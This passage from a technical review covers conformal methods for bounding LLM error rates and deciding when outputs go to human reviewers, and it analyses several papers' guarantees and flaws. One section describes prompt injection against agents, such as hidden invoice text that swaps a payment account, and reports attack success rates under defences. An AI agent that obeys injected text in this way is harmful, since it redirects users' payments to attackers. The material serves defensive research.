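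These numbers count accepted cases only. If a threshold accepts a quarter of inputs, an operator must label about 180 inputs to get 45 accepted cases. Without the fixed order, an operator who tested 200 thresholds and divided δ equally among them would need 149 accepted cases with no errors, rather than 45.

The first threshold also matters, because a scan that fails there certifies nothing. Suppose the strictest thresholds have a true error rate of 2%. If the first one accepts 45 calibration cases, it passes only if all 45 are right, and the probability of that is about 40%. If it accepts 200, up to five errors are allowed and the probability of passing is about 79%. Kotte's experiments included thresholds that accepted as few as 20 cases. An exact test of a 5% target cannot pass with 20 cases, even if all are right, so an operator should start the list at a looser threshold, chosen using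 the scores but not the labels.

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, used the same binomial bound but not the scan. Their system predicts from a question alone whether a cheap model, Mixtral-8x7B, can answer it in place of GPT-4. An error is a question sent to Mixtral that Mixtral gets wrong and GPT-4 gets right. On school mathematics problems, with a 30% target, the system sent 37% of questions to Mixtral with an error rate of 28.0%. A threshold tuned on validation data, with no margin for chance variation, sent 60% with an error rate of 31.7%, which is above the target.

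Uddin and Bauer chose the lowest threshold that passed, even if a stricter one had failed. They defend this by showing that the error rate in their data almost always fell as the threshold rose. That does not restore the guarantee, because the rule can still skip a failed threshold and choose a looser, unsafe one that passed by luck. They acknowledge that a stricter scan exists. They used only one split of the data per task, so they can't estimate how often their rule fails.

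### Trust or Escalate

The fullest test of this approach on LLMs is *Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., ICLR 2025). An LLM judge compares two answers to the same prompt, and an error is a verdict that differs from the human majority. A target of 90% agreement therefore means an error rate of 10% among accepted verdicts.

Jung and colleagues first needed a better confidence score. To compute theirs, called Simulated Annotators, they prompt the judge several times, each time with a few example verdicts from a different human annotator. They average the probability the judge gives each verdict across these prompts and use the higher average as the confidence, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

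On AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chat assistants, the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its accuracy was 21.7 percentage points when confidence came from token probabilities and 9.5 when it came from five simulated annotators. The chance that a right verdict received a higher confidence score than a wrong one rose from 64% to 72%. For the much smaller Mistral-7B, it rose from 46%, which is worse than guessing, to 63%. Most of the benefit for GPT-4 seems to come from prompting the judge repeatedly with varied examples rather than from imitating real people. When Jung and colleagues gave the example verdicts random labels, the gap was still only 11.3 points, and the chance that a right verdict scored higher than a wrong one was 70.5%.

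The cascade of judges runs from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo, and if GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. The operator runs the fixed-sequence test for one judge at a time, using only the calibration cases that earlier judges left undecided. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it meets the target if every judge does. To keep the total failure probability at δ, the operator allots δ/3 to each judge. For a 10% error target, this raises the minimum number of error-free accepted cases from 22 to 33 per judge.

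Jung and colleagues set δ to 10% and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits. They used 500 calibration cases, except for Auto-J, a smaller benchmark for LLM judges, where they used 392. ChatArena contains real conversations with chatbots, and TL;DR contains pairs of summaries.

| Data | Target agreement | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
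| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| ChatArena, one simulated annotator | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

All four success rates are just above the promised 90%. Jung and colleagues also tried GPT-4 alone, using the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set, with no test. Only 47.5% of splits then succeeded on TL;DR and 54.4% on ChatArena, while the acceptance rates were similar, at 57.7% and 60.9%. The cascade was therefore much more reliable with little or no extra deferral, although it could also use two more judges.

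The savings depend on the number of simulated annotators. With one annotator, the cascade at the 85% target cost 0.66 times as much as querying GPT-4 once per comparison. With five, it cost 2.85 times as much as the same GPT-4 baseline, and acceptance rose only from 60.9% to 63.2%. At the 80% target, a cascade without GPT-4 accepted 68.3% of comparisons at about an eighth of GPT-4's cost.

The cascade deferred comparisons that people also found hard. Human annotators agreed with one another 82% of the time on the deferred comparisons and 90% of the time on the accepted ones. Jung and colleagues also calibrated the cascade on answers from one group of chat models and tested it on answers from another, and it still met the target in more than 90% of splits. This shift was fairly mild, since the judges and the type of conversation stayed the same.

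Agreement averaged 85.8% at the 85% target and 80.2% at the 80% target, and it is hard to explain why these averages are so close to the targets. Certifying 80% agreement at δ = 10% with about 390 accepted calibration cases requires observed agreement of about 83% under a single exact test, and the cascade's tests are stricter. Average agreement on new cases should therefore be two or three points above the 80% target, not 0.2. The theorem does not depend on these figures, but another team might get lower acceptance rates than those reported.

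The judges are also old, and Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 are far weaker than current models. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026) tried the cascade's testing rule on somewhat newer open models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families, which answered questions instead of judging answers. The rule again kept average error rates below the targets, but the margin was wide enough that *LEC* proposed a less cautious rule.

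### LEC: a looser rule with a faulty proof

LEC stands for linear expectation constraints. It uses the loosest threshold at which

(k + 1) / m ≤ α

where k is again the number of wrong outputs among m accepted calibration cases. This resembles conformal risk control, but the denominator is the number of accepted cases instead of all cases. In the worked example, the threshold that accepts 300 outputs with 14 errors passes, because 15/300 is exactly 5%. Learn then Test stopped at 250. With no errors, LEC needs only 20 accepted cases for a 5% target instead of 45.

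Wang and colleagues compared LEC with the exact binomial bound over 500 random splits. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, these are the shares of right answers that each method accepted at a 5% target:

| Model | Exact binomial bound | LEC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 99.4% | 100.0% |

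By default, an answer counted as right if its text was similar enough to the reference answer, a generous standard. LEC helps most with models of middling accuracy, and the gain disappears when a model is accurate enough that almost all its answers are accepted.

LEC also works with two models in sequence. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of questions at a 5% target. Passing its uncertain cases to LLaMA-3.1-8B raised acceptance to 33.9%. Adding the same second model to the stronger Qwen2.5-7B barely raised acceptance, from 50.7% to 51.0%. The two models' thresholds had to be chosen together, because calibrating each model separately with LEC missed the target.

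Part of LEC's advantage comes from its weaker guarantee, which covers only the average over calibration sets. On CommonsenseQA, for example, one model's error rate averaged 4.97% against a 5% target. The binomial bound leaves a margin below the target so that most calibration sets meet it.

But LEC does not guarantee the average either. According to its theorem, an accepted output is wrong with probability at most α if the cases are exchangeable. Suppose the score is pure noise and the model is wrong 10% of the time. With α set to 5%, LEC accepts some outputs whenever the 20 highest-scoring calibration cases are all correct, which happens about 12% of the time. Because the score is noise, any new output it accepts is still wrong with probability 10%, twice α.

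The proof chooses the threshold from the calibration cases alone, then wrongly treats the new case as interchangeable with them. Conformal risk control can overcome this problem because its loss never rises with λ, whereas LEC's can. The flaw did little visible harm in the TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA experiments because the scores were informative and the calibration sets had about 4,000 and 5,000 cases, but an operator with 100 labelled cases and a weak score has less protection.

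No other rule can repair the theorem without further assumptions. If the score is useless, any method that sometimes accepts outputs will sometimes accept them by luck, and those outputs will be wrong at the base error rate. Kotte similarly notes that deferring everything is the only valid option when the score is uninformative. Learn then Test avoids the problem by allowing its guarantee to fail with some probability. In the same example, it would accept outputs for at most 10% of calibration sets.

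### SCoRE: the accepted error rate in a batch

Bai and Jin's method, SCoRE, gives an average guarantee that does hold, but it defines the accepted error rate differently. It takes a batch of new outputs and controls the expected share of wrong outputs among those it accepts. If it accepts none, that share counts as zero.

For each output, SCoRE calculates an e-value, a non-negative number E whose product with the output's unknown loss L has an expected value of at most 1. A large e-value is evidence of a small loss. Suppose an operator accepts an output only when E is at least 1/α, and counts the loss as zero otherwise. The accepted loss is then at most α · E · L, so its expected value is at most α. This rule controls the overall rate, and with a 0-or-1 loss it gives the same decisions as conformal risk control.

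To control the accepted rate in a batch of M outputs, SCoRE finds the largest number r such that at least r outputs have e-values of M/(αr) or more, and accepts those outputs. This threshold is lower when more outputs have high e-values.

With a 0-or-1 loss and a small modification, this is equivalent to an older method called conformal selection, which is easier to follow. It estimates the number of errors above each threshold in the batch as

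(k + 1) · M / (n + 1)

and divides this by the number of batch outputs above the threshold. It then uses the loosest threshold where the result is at most α. Suppose the operator in the worked example has a batch of 1,000 new outputs, and 300 of them score above the threshold that let through 14 calibration errors. The estimate is 15 errors among 300 outputs, or 5%, so the system accepts all 300.

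The number is the same as under LEC, but SCoRE's guarantee is valid because a batch with no accepted outputs counts as zero error. If the score is pure noise and the base error rate is 10%, SCoRE can meet a target of α = 5% only by accepting nothing in at least half of the batches. When it accepts outputs, about 10% of them are wrong. An operator who looks only at batches with accepted outputs could therefore see an error rate above α.

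With a batch of one, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is 1 if the system accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control already uses this loss, so the guarantee on the error rate among accepted outputs becomes a guarantee on the error rate among all inputs. SCoRE therefore suits an archive of 10,000 documents better than a service that has to answer each request as it arrives.

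SCoRE's main advantage over conformal selection is that it handles losses between 0 and 1. A radiology report, for example, could have a loss based on how many of its findings differ from an expert's. Operators can also account for some outputs being more valuable to release than others. Bai and Jin show that, with enough data, the best score for controlling the accepted rate ranks outputs by their expected loss minus the target, divided by the value of releasing them.

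### Selective conformal risk control: sets of answers

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) bounds the average loss on accepted inputs directly, without counting batches with no accepted inputs as zero loss. This is possible because the system returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one.

The method has two thresholds. The first determines which inputs the system accepts. The system sets it from the confidence scores of the calibration cases and the new case together, without using labels. Because this treats the new case like the others, the accepted cases remain exchangeable. The system then applies ordinary conformal risk control to the accepted calibration cases to set the second threshold, which determines how many answers to include. Adding answers to a set cannot remove the right one, so the loss never rises as the sets grow.

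This guarantee still holds when the score is noisy, because the sets become larger. But an operator who has to release one medication name or one account number can't use a set of five. With a single answer, the only way to reduce the loss is to defer more. Recalculating the threshold for every new input also takes a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues offer a faster version that reuses the same thresholds and has a high-probability guarantee.

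Their method also lets the operator set a minimum acceptance rate, and *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies the acceptance rate and the error rate among accepted outputs together. Of these methods, Learn then Test best fits a service that calibrates once and releases single answers as requests arrive, because its guarantee applies to the error rate among outputs accepted at the threshold in use. Sequential versions can repeat the test as new labels come in.

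## Averages over groups, fields and whole tasks

An error rate can meet its target on average and still be very high for a minority of cases. Suppose 95% of a clinic's notes are typed and 5% are scans of handwriting, and the system's error rate is 3% on typed notes and 43% on scans. The average error rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 43% = 5%, which meets a 5% target.

This can happen with either error rate. The overall error rate weights each group by its share of inputs, and the accepted error rate weights each group by its share of accepted outputs. A group with a share p of the cases can have an error rate as high as α/p. With a 5% target, the system could get every scan wrong as long as it made no errors on typed notes. A high-probability guarantee does not prevent this because, as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes, guarantees for a single calibration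 set still average over later cases.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They then used an earlier conformal method to remove doubtful claims, aiming to leave at most three false ones in each biography. With a single threshold for everyone, the method failed more often for people whose pages had few views, who probably appear less in the model's training data.

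### Why no method can guarantee every individual case

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every input, so that the chance of releasing a wrong output would be at most 5% for every note. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can promise this without assumptions about the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, for any given input, a method can never rule out an abrupt change at exactly that input.

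The same argument applies to accepting and deferring. Suppose the model writes the same output for a new note, with the same score, in two worlds, but the output is right in one and wrong in the other. The worlds differ only for this note and a few nearly identical ones, which almost never appear in a calibration set. Calibration sets from the two worlds therefore look alike, and the system accepts the output equally often in both. Under the guarantee, the system can accept the output at most 5% of the time where it is wrong, so the same limit applies where it is right. This is true of any note, so the system has to defer at least 95% of outputs, however good the model is.

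Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, covering every group that makes up at least a set share of cases, such as 10%. An operator can get this by tightening the overall target. If errors make up at most 0.5% of all cases, they make up at most 5% of any group that contains a tenth of the cases. In the worked example with 999 calibration cases, the system could then accept only 4 wrong calibration outputs instead of 49. Barber and colleagues proved that, for prediction intervals, essentially no method does better, because the guarantee has to cover every possible group, including one that contains all the errors.

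The operator can make the guarantee easier to meet by limiting which groups count. Barber and colleagues measure the variety of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of calibration cases, the operator can again do no better than tighten the overall target. If it is well below the number of calibration cases in the smallest group, a useful guarantee is possible.

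### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest approach uses a few non-overlapping groups that the operator defines in advance, such as typed notes and scans. Mondrian calibration sets a separate threshold for each group by applying conformal risk control to that group's calibration cases alone. The expected share of wrong releases is then at most α in each group.

Each group needs its own labeled cases, at least 19 for a 5% target or 99 for a 1% target. If scans are 5% of notes, a random sample has to contain about 1,980 notes to include 99 scans. The operator can label fewer notes by oversampling scans, because each threshold depends only on its own group.

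Small groups also get less reliable thresholds. A random sample of 999 notes would contain about 50 scans, and the rule would allow one accepted error among them, since 2/51 is 3.9% and 3/51 is 5.9%. The expected error rate on scans would be at most 3.9%, but up to 28% of calibration sets would give a threshold with an actual rate above 5%. Controlling the error rate among accepted cases takes more labels. If the operator uses Learn then Test on five groups and splits a 10% failure probability equally among them, each group needs at least 77 accepted cases with no errors to certify a 5% target, compared with 45 for a single group.

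The system must be able to tell which group a new input belongs to before anyone knows the right answer, so an operator can calibrate separately for scans but not for "notes that the model misreads". Each group's error rate is still an average, so the rate on scans could be low for most doctors' handwriting and very high for one doctor's.

Cherian and colleagues developed a method that handles overlapping groups and continuous features, such as page views. They use quantile regression to fit a single formula that predicts a case's threshold from its features, for example the threshold that would be strict enough for 90% of similar cases. The fit includes the new case, with a trial value for its unknown score, so that it treats this case like the calibration cases. If the features indicate group membership, the guarantee holds for every group, on average over calibration sets.

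This made the error rate on the biographies about the same at every level of popularity, because the method kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. The least-viewed group made up 1.5% of the data, so even a calibration set of 5,890 biographies contained only about 88 from that group.

Cherian and colleagues' method can also relax the guarantee for hard inputs. One answer about the shingles vaccine lost nearly all its text under a 90% guarantee but kept nearly all of it at 63%. The weaker guarantee may help a reader who sees the 63%, but a system that releases outputs without review would make more errors.

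### What counts as one case

An LLM agent acts through software instead of only writing text, so its errors can be counted in several ways, and a 5% error target means little until the operator chooses one. To pay a supplier, an agent might read an email, look up an account and make a payment. Each step is a tool call, a structured command with fields such as an account number and an amount. If every task takes 10 tool calls with four fields each, and the agent fills in one wrong account number per task, the error rate is 2.5% of fields, 10% of tool calls and 100% of tasks.

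### Separate thresholds for each type of field

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies fields under prompt injection, an attack in which text in an email or web page redirects the agent. For example, hidden text in an invoice might replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. Untrusted text can reasonably affect the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each field a role, such as target (a recipient or an account), credential, command or content. An error occurs when the system accepts a field whose value was changed by untrusted text against the user's wishes. The system has more confidence in a value that is more similar to the user's request than to the untrusted text.

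Target fields made up about 12% of all fields in their data. If an operator limits only the average error rate over all fields to 1%, about 8% of target fields can have errors. To guarantee 1% for target fields by controlling the average, the operator has to lower the overall limit to 0.12%. Barber and colleagues found that arbitrary groups require the same kind of tightening. Rahman and colleagues prove that any system given only the average loss of each tool call has to tighten its limit this way, because the average doesn't show whether the errors are in recipients or in email bodies.

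Their alternative is Mondrian calibration, which here sets a separate threshold for each role. The clearest result came from InjecAgent, a set of prompt-injection tests, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. With a single threshold and a target error rate of 10%, the error rate over all fields was 2.9%, but the system accepted every target field that an attacker had changed. With role-level thresholds, it accepted none of them.

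The comparison is less clear on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work. With GPT-4o and a 10% target for the average over fields, the error rate on target fields was 10.5%, compared with 0% for role-level thresholds. But the 10.5% comes from a single split of the data, and the average over 20 splits was 5.0%. The role-level thresholds also had a stricter target of 1%.

In a fairer test, Rahman and colleagues also gave the single-threshold methods a 1% target and tried four ways of weighting errors. Every version exceeded the target on some models, with error rates of up to 21.2% on target fields. One version completed only 0.4% of tasks on one model. Role-level thresholds kept the error rate between 0% and 0.3% on all six models.

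This safety came with a large trade-off. The table shows averages over the six models on AgentDojo. When the system rejects a field, it can drop the tool call or restore a trusted value, if one is available. The fixed threshold imitates an earlier defence called PACT and has no statistical guarantee.

| Method | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, dropping calls | Tasks completed, restoring values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
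|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| One calibrated threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Role-level thresholds | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The fixed threshold stopped most attacks with much smaller drawbacks, so role-level calibration is worthwhile mainly where an operator needs the guarantee. Rahman and colleagues estimated the completion rates from recorded runs and did not re-run the agent to see how it would respond to a rejection.

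Rare roles may have too few labels to calibrate separately. Each calibration set had between 145 and 531 target fields, enough for a 1% risk level, but at most 22 credential fields. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. They observed no credential errors, but the guarantee covers only the pool's average, which could again hide failures in its rarest role.

The error rate also depends on how common attacks are. In the AgentDojo data, attackers tried to change 85% to 94% of target fields. If they attacked only 1% of these fields, a system could let every attack through and still have a 1% error rate. An operator can instead calibrate on attacked fields alone, so that the guarantee limits the share of attacks that succeed, however common attacks are.

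### CORA: deciding when a phone agent should stop

A guarantee for fields does not cover an agent that calls the wrong tool. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead calibrates on whole actions, for an agent that operates a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian estimates the risk of each proposed action from the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. Conformal risk control then sets the risk threshold for carrying out the action. The loss is 1 if the system carries out a harmful action and 0 otherwise.

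Only some rejected actions go to a person. A second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to ask the user for confirmation, have the agent reconsider, or abort. In Feng and colleagues' examples, it asked for confirmation before a one-tap purchase and aborted a request to share a document of passwords.

Feng and colleagues' loss limits the harmful actions let through as a share of all proposed actions. They write instead that a 1% target limits harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out on its own. In a test on 1,075 actions with a 5% target, the Guardian let through 90% of actions. The harmful ones among them were 2.4% of all actions, or 2.7% of those it let through.

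The Diagnostician seems to have undone some of this protection, probably because it released some actions that the Guardian had rejected. In another test at the same threshold, the system with the Diagnostician carried out 93.3% of actions, and harmful ones made up 5.7% of all actions, above the target. Conformal risk control assumes that a deferred action causes no harm, so its guarantee does not cover mistakes made after deferral.

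Feng and colleagues also built Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 tasks involving potential harm and 150 harmless ones. CORA used the Diagnostician for 19.2% of actions in the harmful set but only 0.4% in the harmless set. In the harmful set, adding CORA to the agent raised the share of actions carried out from 44.4% to 79.8%, and harmful actions from 3.6% to 4.4% of all actions.

These comparisons are hard to trust. Feng and colleagues call the share of actions carried out the "goal achievement rate", but it does not measure whether the agent finished its tasks. For one baseline model, they report that harmful actions were 0.40% of all actions but 0.34% of those carried out, which is impossible under their definitions. In a test of task completion, the agent finished eight of 20 ordinary tasks with CORA and six without it, a difference too small to show an improvement.

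### From steps to whole tasks

A user usually cares about whether a task ends in harm, not about the error rate per tap. If a task has 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With 100 steps it is 63%.

Steps in the same task usually depend on one another, so they also may not be exchangeable calibration cases. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, works out what an operator can conclude without assuming independence. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the step error rates, here 20%, and could be as low as 1% if the same tasks fail at every step. The 18% figure is an upper limit only if each step's guarantee also holds among tasks whose earlier steps all succeeded, which ordinary calibration does not ensure.

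Even knowing how often each pair of steps fails together is not enough to determine how often at least one step in a task fails. Li constructs two three-step processes in which each step fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. At least one step fails in 73% of tasks in one process and 96% in the other.

An operator can still guarantee a 1% task error rate by dividing the target among the steps. With 20 steps, the target for each is 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration cases instead of 99 and sends many more steps to review. Dividing the target can be stricter than necessary. In Li's two-step test on network-intrusion data, giving each step half of a 10% target led to failures on 7.3% of inputs, partly because the steps sometimes failed on the same inputs.

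The alternative is to treat the whole task as one case. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) stops the agent at the first action whose confidence is too low and hands control to a person or an isolated test environment. The loss is 1 if any harm occurred before that point. Yu and colleagues used 984 recorded AgentDojo tasks by Qwen2.5-14B, half for calibration and half for testing. When they calibrated on individual steps with a 5% target, the step error rate was 2.7%, but harm occurred in 13.3% of tasks, the same as with no safeguard.

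Calibrating on whole tasks cut this to about 3.5%. However, the system interrupted about half the tasks, and the share the agent finished on its own fell from 43.6% to about 17%. At the same target with Qwen3-14B, it stopped nearly every task. The step-based version also judged each action without seeing the earlier ones, so the unit of calibration may not explain the whole difference in harm.

To calibrate on whole tasks, an operator needs recordings of complete tasks that ran without the safeguard and are exchangeable with those in deployment, but the steps within a task can depend on one another in any way. After fixing the score and the definition of harm, the operator replays each recording to see where each threshold would have stopped the agent. Harm must still count if the agent later repairs it, because otherwise letting a task run longer could reduce its loss. The safeguard also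 can't warn the agent or edit its instructions before stopping it, since this would change the later steps and make the recordings unrepresentative of deployment.

A 1% target requires at least 99 recorded tasks, or 1,980 labelled steps if each task has 20. If the operator wants the guarantee to hold separately for five types of task, the minimum is 495 tasks.

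## How many outputs have to go to reviewers

Deferring an output removes at most one error, so the base error rate μ sets a minimum amount of review. In the worked example, 250 of the 999 calibration outputs are wrong, and a 5% overall target allows at most 49 of them to go unreviewed. Reviewers therefore need to see at least the other 201, or 20% of outputs. In general, when μ is above the overall target α, the system must defer at least μ − α of all inputs.

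The minimum for an accepted-error target is slightly higher. Suppose the system defers a share d of inputs. Errors among the deferred outputs make up at most d of all inputs, and errors among the accepted ones make up at most α(1 − d). Every error is in one group or the other, so

μ ≤ d + α(1 − d), which gives d ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

With μ at 25% and α at 5%, this is about 21%. The formula applies to any method, even one that identifies every wrong output, though Kotte presents it as a limit on distribution-free methods. More calibration data cannot lower this minimum.

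Before calibrating anything, an operator can use a labelled sample to estimate the minimum share of outputs that must go to reviewers. If 25% of 1,000 labelled outputs are wrong, the estimate is 21%, but Kotte's correction for sampling error lowers the minimum the operator can be confident of to about 17%.

### Perfect and useless scores

The worked example defers 599 outputs, nearly three times the minimum of 201. A score that ranked all 749 right outputs above every wrong one would achieve that minimum. The extra 398 are right outputs that score below the fiftieth-highest-scoring wrong one.

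If the score were random noise, about a quarter of the outputs above any threshold would be wrong. The fiftieth wrong output would be about two hundredth from the top, so the system would defer 80% of outputs. In general, a system with a useless score must defer a fraction 1 − α/μ of outputs to meet an overall target, and all of them to meet an accepted-error target.

| Score | Deferred, 5% overall target | Deferred, 5% accepted-error target |
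|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% | 21% |
| Worked example | 60% | 75% |
| Random noise | 80% | 100% |

The 75% deferral rate comes from Learn then Test, which includes a margin for chance. The next threshold would have deferred 70% of outputs with an observed error rate of 4.7%, so the margin accounts for about 5 percentage points. Most of the remaining gap comes from the score.

When losses can fall between 0 and 1, even a system with a perfect score may have to defer more than the minimum, because deferring an output with a loss of 0.5 removes only half as much harm as deferring one with a loss of 1. In one of Kotte's examples, losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the target is 0.25. The formula gives a minimum deferral rate of 33%, but the system has to defer the worst 50% of outputs.

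### How much a better score helps

Researchers usually measure how well a score ranks outputs by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random score has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

A better score can greatly reduce review without any change to the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for a small model, Qwen-7B, on multiple-choice science questions. At an accepted error rate of 10%, the average likelihood of the answer's tokens let the system accept 0.9% of answers. Asking the model to check its own answer raised this to 46.3%. Both figures are points on a curve of error against acceptance and come with no guarantee on the error rate.

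The advantage only partly carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With 80% of answers accepted, the error rate was 39.5% for self-checking, 44.4% for average likelihood and 37.5% for total likelihood. An operator therefore has to compare scores on their own task, using labelled cases outside the calibration set.

Combining scores can also help. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), AUROC on mathematics tasks averaged 81% for stated confidence and 79% for agreement between samples, but 88% for the two together.

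### Kotte's test of 716 configurations

Kotte's study tested how often an operator could certify an accepted-error target. It covered six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters: four versions of Qwen2.5, plus Gemma-3 and Ministral. Three of the eight datasets were for extracting names from text, two for open question answering, two for multiple-choice exams, and one for filling in structured records in JSON. Combining the models and datasets with up to six confidence scores and targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% gave 716 configurations. Kotte used 60% of each dataset for calibration and set the failure probability δ at 10%.

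Some of the losses were fractions, such as the share of fields a model got wrong, so the exact binomial test did not apply. Kotte compared three alternatives. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin to the average loss. This margin assumes that losses vary as widely as possible, so it depends only on the number of accepted cases. The empirical Bernstein bound uses a smaller margin when the observed losses vary little. The betting method starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each case that the loss will be below α. A threshold passes if the stake reaches 1/δ, here 10. If the threshold is unsafe, the probability of reaching that stake is at most δ.

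The second column below, calculated from Kotte's formulas, gives the smallest number of accepted cases needed to certify a 5% target when none of them has any loss. The exact binomial test, where it applies, needs 45 cases.

| Method | Loss-free cases needed | Configurations certified |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 600 | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein | 141 | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting | 95 | 80 (11.2%) |

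The JSON dataset had only 360 calibration cases, so Hoeffding's bound could not have certified a 5% target there even if the models had made no mistakes. Nearly all the certified configurations nevertheless came from this dataset:

| Task | Average loss, accepting everything | Minimum deferral, 10% target | Configurations | Certified: Hoeffding / Bernstein / betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name extraction | 46% | 40% | 324 | 2 / 4 / 4 |
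| Question answering | 62% | 58% | 160 | 1 / 2 / 2 |
| Multiple choice | 42% | 36% | 144 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| JSON records | 3% | 0% | 88 | 47 / 65 / 72 |

At targets of 5% and 10%, no method certified anything outside JSON. The JSON tasks followed templates, which may have made them unusually easy.

Kotte attributes the failures on the other tasks to their high base error rates. Weak scores also contributed, since a minimum deferral of 40% still leaves room to accept 60% of outputs. Agreement between ten samples ranked outputs best on seven of the eight datasets, with an AUROC between 60% and 82%. The gap between the model's first and second choice of token was best on JSON, at 82%, but scored only 49% to 62% elsewhere. Combining scores raised AUROC by just 0.4 points on average and led to no new certifications. Kotte did not test the model's stated confidence.

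The testing procedure may also have missed some safe thresholds, so the low counts don't prove that these tasks had none. Kotte's scan could start with as few as 20 accepted cases, and it stopped at the first failure. Hoeffding's bound needs at least 38 cases without a loss to meet a 20% target, and 150 to meet a 10% target, so a scan that started with 20 would stop at its first test even if none of them had a loss.

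Looser targets helped somewhat. At a 40% error target, the best method certified 28% of the combinations of model, dataset and score for name extraction, 13% for question answering and 19% for multiple choice. Few operators could release outputs with that much error, although Kotte suggests such targets for triage.

The certified thresholds were reliable on new cases from the same datasets. In separate tests, however, most thresholds set on one dataset missed a 10% target on another. Over five random splits, only one certified configuration exceeded its target, and it did so in only one split. This is far below the 10% that δ allows, which suggests that the margins were wider than necessary. In an appendix, Kotte tried the Hoeffding–Bentkus test, a standard choice for Learn then Test. It certified 94 configurations, and over the five splits 6 of its 479 certified thresholds exceeded their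 targets. That is well within the allowed rate, so an operator with fractional losses has good reason to prefer this test to the three main methods.

### Base error when the ranking is equally good

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of the effect of the base error rate. The paper presents a successor to LEC and an exact counterexample to LEC's guarantee. Its experiments tested four Qwen models on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, where the scores ranked errors about equally well, with AUROCs of roughly 79% to 85%.

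With a target error rate of 20% among accepted answers, the better of the two versions accepted 61% to 78% of answers on CommonsenseQA but only 0.4% to 39% on TriviaQA. On CommonsenseQA, the models' error rates were already close to the target, at about 16% to 20%, when nearly every answer was accepted. On TriviaQA, thresholds with an error rate of about 20% accepted only 35% to 64% of answers, even without a safety margin.

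The method itself caused some of the deferrals. Qwen2.5-32B would have met the target on CommonsenseQA even if every answer had been accepted, but the method deferred 22% of them. Learn then Test accepted more answers in 51 of the 60 settings that Wang and colleagues compared.

### Lower error rates in newer models

Kotte's models are small by the standards of December 2026, and the larger models in the study made fewer errors. In extracting names from news articles, average loss fell from 42% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 24% for the 72-billion-parameter version. That lowers the minimum share of outputs that go to reviewers at a 10% target from 36% to 16%.

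Newer models do even better on some tasks. The table uses results from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which covers the American law school admission test, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which scores 615 questions in two ways. The last column shows how many outputs, at minimum, must go to reviewers to meet a 5% accepted-error target.

| Model and test | Average loss | Minimum deferral |
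|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LSAT practice questions | 2.7% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5, business, standard scoring | 12.0% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5, business, complete-answer scoring | 49.1% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, business, standard scoring | 36.1% | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, business, complete-answer scoring | 86.8% | 86% |

If μ is below α, the system could in principle accept every output, and the operator can consider a stricter target. But the minimum share that must go to reviewers depends heavily on what counts as an error. The stricter scoring rule raises Claude Fable 5's average loss by 37 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's average loss is within about a point of Fable 5's under either rule. An operator who needs complete answers would still have to send nearly half of them to reviewers.

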